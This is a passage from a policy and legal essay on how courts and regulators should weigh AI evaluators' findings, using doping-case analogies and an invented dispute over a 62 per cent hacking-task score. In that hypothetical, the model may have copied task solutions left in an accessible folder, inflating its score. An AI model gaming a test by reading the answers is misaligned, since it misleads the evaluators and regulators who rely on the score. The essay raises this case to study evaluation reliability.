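A challenger can measure the evaluator's work against the written standard. Landis lost several objections because no rule covered the practice he complained about. For an AI test, the standard would need to fix the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating before anyone saw a score. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar plan for each evaluation. The evaluator would record the plan before testing, document any later changes, and separate planned tests from exploratory ones in its report.

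Raw data means the full logs of what the model did, stored so that nobody can change them undetected. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that records which are preserved but alterable are not evidence. The Beijing laboratory's reconstructed record illustrates this problem. The paper also notes that the auditing standard ISO/IEC 42006 covers impartiality but not the quality of evidence, so accreditation under it would not meet this condition.

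For the independent repeat, another organisation would test the same saved version of the model. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending a contested finding to a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work. A reserve fund would pay for the review, and neither the companies that finance the fund nor the original evaluator could block it.

Error rates are the hardest condition to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines inter-rater reliability as the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. That is worth measuring, but auditors can agree and all be wrong, so measuring accuracy requires test cases with known answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing such cases into evaluators' ordinary work so that evaluators do not know which ones are tests. An evaluator that made no mistakes on 60 test models could still have a true error rate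 of almost 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 models without a mistake. Published error rates will therefore be rough for years, but publishing them will still be much better than having none.

The conditions might give developers four more things to dispute, but an accreditor could prevent much of this by checking the standard and the error rates in advance. Only the logs and the repeat would then need checking in each case. A more serious problem is that the developer may control whether the evaluator can meet the conditions. For example, nobody can repeat the test if the developer deletes the saved model. A developer should not be able to defeat the presumption by causing such a failure.

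### No presumption

California gives evaluators' findings no special legal force. It enacted a revised SB 813 in September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

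The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected to the defence that the original bill gave certified developers, because immunity gives companies less reason to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor hoped to become a certifier.

The case against a presumption is strongest while the science is young. A presumption treats a score just above the threshold the same as one far above it. Without one, a tribunal can give the narrow result less weight. It can also consider several small faults together, which the Landis panels largely failed to do. Evaluators would have good reason to measure their accuracy, because they would have to defend it whenever someone contested a finding.

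However, weighing all the evidence afresh is expensive, and tribunals may defer even without a formal presumption. The 2008 Landis panel used the laboratory's accreditation as evidence that disputed practices were sound. A tribunal could rely on an AI evaluator's accreditation in the same way, without asking whether the evaluator had kept its logs or knew its error rate.

For now, no presumption is the better rule, because evaluators' error rates are still largely unknown. An earned presumption would be better for an evaluator that met all four conditions. It would spare that evaluator from proving every routine step again and give other evaluators a reason to meet the conditions too.

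### A disputed score of 62 per cent

An invented case shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a regulator may restrict any AI model that completes more than 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. An accredited evaluator gives a model 200 attempts, counts 124 successes and reports 62 per cent. If the attempts are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 55 to 69 per cent, so luck is a poor explanation for a score above 50 per cent.

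The regulator restricts the model and the developer objects. The regulator has the overall burden of proof, and the tribunal must be 75 per cent sure. The developer proves three breaches of the evaluator's written standard:

- staff used version 3 of the software that gives the model its tools, when the standard required version 4;
- the logs of 40 attempts are missing, along with those of the matching attempts in a repeat run;
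- the same staff carried out the repeat, although the standard required different people.

The repeat also used version 3 and gave 61 per cent. Combining the two runs narrows the interval to about 57 to 66 per cent but does not correct a fault that both runs share.

At first neither side has evidence of how the breaches affected the score. Given the breaches, the tribunal is 70 per cent sure that a proper test would have put the model above 50. Under the 2003 rule, any breach shifts the burden of proof to the regulator, which cannot satisfy the tribunal that the breaches were harmless, so the finding falls, as it did in the Landaluce case. Under the 2009 rule, the finding stands because the developer must first show that a breach could reasonably have caused it, and has not done so. With no presumption, the regulator loses because 70 per cent is not enough to meet the standard of proof.

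The developer then discovers that version 3 left the solutions to some tasks in a folder the model could open. This affected the same 40 attempts, of which 36 succeeded. The standard counts copying as failure, so if the model copied 24 or more of those answers, its score should have been 50 per cent or lower. The logs would have shown how many it copied. Without them, the tribunal is only 60 per cent sure that the model was above the threshold. The developer can now satisfy the 2009 rule too, so it wins under all three.

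Finally, another evaluator repeats the 40 attempts on the saved model with version 4 and counts 30 successes. With the 88 successes in the other 160 attempts, the total is 118 in 200, or 59 per cent, with an interval of about 52 to 66. The tribunal is now 95 per cent sure, and the finding stands whichever rule applies.

| Evidence before the tribunal | How sure it is that a proper test would exceed 50 | 2003 rule | 2009 rule | No presumption |
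|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three breaches, with no known effect | 70% | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| The model could also have read the answers | 60% | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| A correct repeat also gives 59 per cent | 95% | Stands | Stands | Stands |

The 2003 rule gives the same results here as no presumption because the developer has proved the breaches it alleged, but the results could differ if a breach were in doubt. Suppose the only complaint is about the tool version, and the tribunal thinks it 45 per cent likely that staff used the wrong version. The developer has not proved a breach, so the finding stands under the 2003 and 2009 rules. With no presumption, the tribunal would count that 45 per cent chance against the finding. If that left the tribunal only 70 per cent sure that the score was above 50, the regulator would lose.

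The case also exposes a gap in the 2009 rule. Losing a log after a run cannot raise the score, so a missing log cannot be the breach that caused the finding. It matters only once the developer has found another breach that could have caused the finding, and the log may be the only record of that breach. An evaluator that kept no logs would therefore be safer than one whose logs showed a breach. Requiring evaluators to retain their data in order to receive the presumption closes this gap. The evaluator in this dispute would have failed both that condition and the requirement for an independent repeat, so the tribunal would have decided the first stage without a presumption and rejected the finding.

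### What the developer knows

An athlete usually knows far less than the laboratory about how the analysis was done, but an AI developer usually knows more about its model than the evaluator does. The developer has the training records, its own test results and enough computing power to run the evaluation tasks many times.

This makes the 2009 burden fairer to a developer than to an athlete. Jenkins could not have a laboratory in Ghent retest her urine with different analysts, but the developer in the invented case could run its model with both versions of the tools and measure the difference. If it can do this but offers only speculation, the tribunal can reasonably suspect that the difference was small.

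But the developer needs the tasks and the evaluator's records to make that comparison, and evaluators often keep their tasks secret. When they do, a neutral evaluator could make the comparison for both sides. If the original evaluator won't allow this either, it should lose the presumption, because the developer then faces the same difficulty as an athlete trying to see a laboratory's files.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information. Usually, it is fairest for whoever controlled the record to bear it. The Beijing panel reasoned similarly about the laboratory's withheld manual. Responsibility for AI logs is less obvious, since evaluators who work inside a company may store them on its equipment. If the developer's system deleted the logs, the developer should not benefit from the gap.

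A developer's engineers might also notice during the test that the evaluator is using the wrong tools, say nothing, and object only if the score is bad. Athletes rarely know enough to do this. A tribunal could prevent it by requiring developers to report any fault in the setup when they notice it. A developer that stayed silent could still ask for the test to be repeated correctly, but it should not be able to void the finding because of that fault alone.

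### Findings below the threshold

In doping disputes, the presumption matters almost entirely for positive results, because a negative result leads to no charge. In AI, a finding below the threshold may allow a developer to release a model. A regulator, a foreign government or an injured person may then want to contest the finding, and they generally know less about the model than the developer does.

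The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which a legislator introduced in December 2025, would protect only findings in the developer's favour. If a licensed organisation had verified a model against a particular risk, courts would presume that the developer was not liable for an injury arising from that risk. Rebutting this would be harder than rebutting the presumption in the 2009 Code:

| | 2009 Code | Ohio bill |
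|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the challenger must attack | The laboratory's | The developer's or other defendant's |
| What the challenger must prove | A departure from the Standard | A listed fault, such as misleading the evaluator or reckless misconduct |
| Required link | The departure could reasonably have caused the finding | The fault was a proximate cause of the injury |
| Standard of proof | Balance of probability for the departure | Clear and convincing evidence for both the fault and the link |
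| If the challenger succeeds | The organisation must prove the departure harmless | The presumption ends, but no new burden falls on the defendant |

The Ohio bill's list of faults does not include a mistake by the evaluator. Even if an injured person proved that the evaluator had used the wrong tools and lost its logs, the presumption would survive if the developer had done nothing wrong. The state would have to revoke the evaluator's licence if a verified model caused a material harm of the kind the evaluator was meant to prevent, though there might first be a chance to correct the problem. Revocation might deter careless evaluators, but it would not help the person already injured.

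One argument for the bill is that a developer that tells an honest evaluator everything and follows its instructions has arguably done what society can ask of it, and should not be held responsible for somebody else's mistake. The argument is much weaker if the developer chose the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if they did not get the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues would have a separate body choose and pay the evaluator. California's new law lets evaluators take payment from the company they assess if the payment does not depend on the result.

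Connecticut's pilot programme for verifiers, which starts in October 2027, treats a verification differently depending on who is suing. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), a developer may use a verification as evidence when a private person sues over an injury or property damage within the verification's scope. The developer may not use it against the attorney general or a state agency, and it creates no presumption in those cases. That exclusion seems too strict as a rule of evidence, since a careful evaluation could help a court even when the state is suing, but it sensibly prevents a private evaluator from constraining the state.

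There is also a statistical reason for caution. Cen and Alur point out that a significance test can reject the null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. Suppose a model completes 22 of 50 tasks, or 44 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 30 to 58 per cent, so the test has not shown that the model's true success rate is below 50 per cent. At the same observed rate, the evaluator would need about 263 attempts to bring the top of the interval down to 50 per cent. Even then, the result would show only the performance the evaluator had managed to get from the model.

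An evaluator's finding that a model is below a danger threshold may be right more often than a finding that it is above. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are truly above the threshold, and evaluators catch 70 of them but wrongly place 45 of the other 900 above it. Of the 115 findings above the threshold, 39 per cent are wrong, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 885 below it. On these invented figures, relying on a finding below the threshold still carries more expected harm if releasing a dangerous model does at least 12 times as much harm as restricting a safe one. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the difference could easily be greater.

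Whether a finding is above or below the threshold, the only presumption should therefore be that a qualifying evaluator followed its written procedure. Nobody should presume from a low score that the model lacks the ability tested. To challenge a finding above the threshold, the developer should have to show a breach of procedure that could have raised the score. To challenge one below it, a regulator should be able to show a breach that could have lowered the score, or order another test without proving any breach.

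A foreign government has even less reason to defer. Countries that follow the Code have agreed to rely on laboratories that WADA accredits, but AI has no comparable body. Connecticut's pilot leaves even recognition by other American states to later legislation, which Connecticut officials must consider by the end of 2028. Without an agreement between countries, a finding should have the force of a presumption only in the jurisdiction where the evaluator is accredited.

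### Testing the model again

Evaluators can repeat the same test on a saved model any number of times, unlike a urine sample, which degrades and runs out. In the hypothetical dispute, a correct repeat settled the matter under every rule, so a tribunal should normally order one before it considers burdens of proof.

This works only if somebody has kept the version that was tested. Developers update their models and withdraw old ones, and a different harness can change the score of the same version. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version, tools and conditions that the evaluator tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes certifications that lapse or trigger a review after a material change. A presumption should have the same limits. If a later version with new safeguards scores 41 per cent, that may be a reason to lift the restrictions on it, but it does not show that the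 earlier version's score of 62 per cent was wrong.

The developer should therefore have to keep the tested version of the model until the time for a challenge has passed, and the evaluator should keep its tools and tasks. The finding should keep its presumption if the developer discards the model, but lose it if the evaluator discards the test.

Unlimited repeats would let a developer keep testing until chance produced a low score. A model with a true success rate of 55 per cent has about a 9 per cent chance of scoring 50 per cent or less in a run of 200 attempts. If the developer can ask for five more runs, the chance that at least one comes out that low is about 37 per cent. The parties should agree beforehand on the number of repeats and combine all the results, including the original ones unless a proved fault affected them.

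### Whether the test measures the danger

An evaluator can follow its standard perfectly and still use a test that does not measure the danger. For example, the hacking tasks might be much easier than real attacks, or the model might have seen the solutions in training. Kalkar and colleagues treat this as separate from an evaluator's competence, because applying a method properly does not show that the method supports the conclusion. Veerpalu made the same kind of argument about the growth hormone limits.

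Suppose researchers find that only four of ten models that scored above 50 per cent could carry out a realistic attack. A correctly measured score of 62 per cent would then fall well short of proving that a model was dangerous, and repeating the test would not make the evidence stronger.

AI tests should get a weaker presumption of validity than the one WADA adopted after the Veerpalu decision. The tests change quickly, which leaves less time to discover their faults, and researchers have less experience checking scores against what models do outside the test. The presumption could shift only the burden of production. Once a challenger offered credible evidence that the test was invalid, the side relying on it would have to prove it was valid. A new test should get no presumption until outside scientists have examined the data behind it, and a substantial revision should require a new review.

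Regulators could publish the evidence for a test after the first challenge and use it again, so they would not have to prepare a new defense in every case, and a later challenger would need something new. If the evidence were poor, it would be better to learn this from the first case than to presume the test valid in later ones. Kalkar and colleagues would also require evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question, and a presumption of validity should never apply to an answer given after such a disclosure.

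The threshold itself needs different treatment. If lawmakers choose 50 per cent out of caution, that is a policy decision, and a developer should not be able to reopen it in every dispute. But if they justify the number with a scientific claim, such as that models below it cannot carry out a serious attack, that claim needs evidence.
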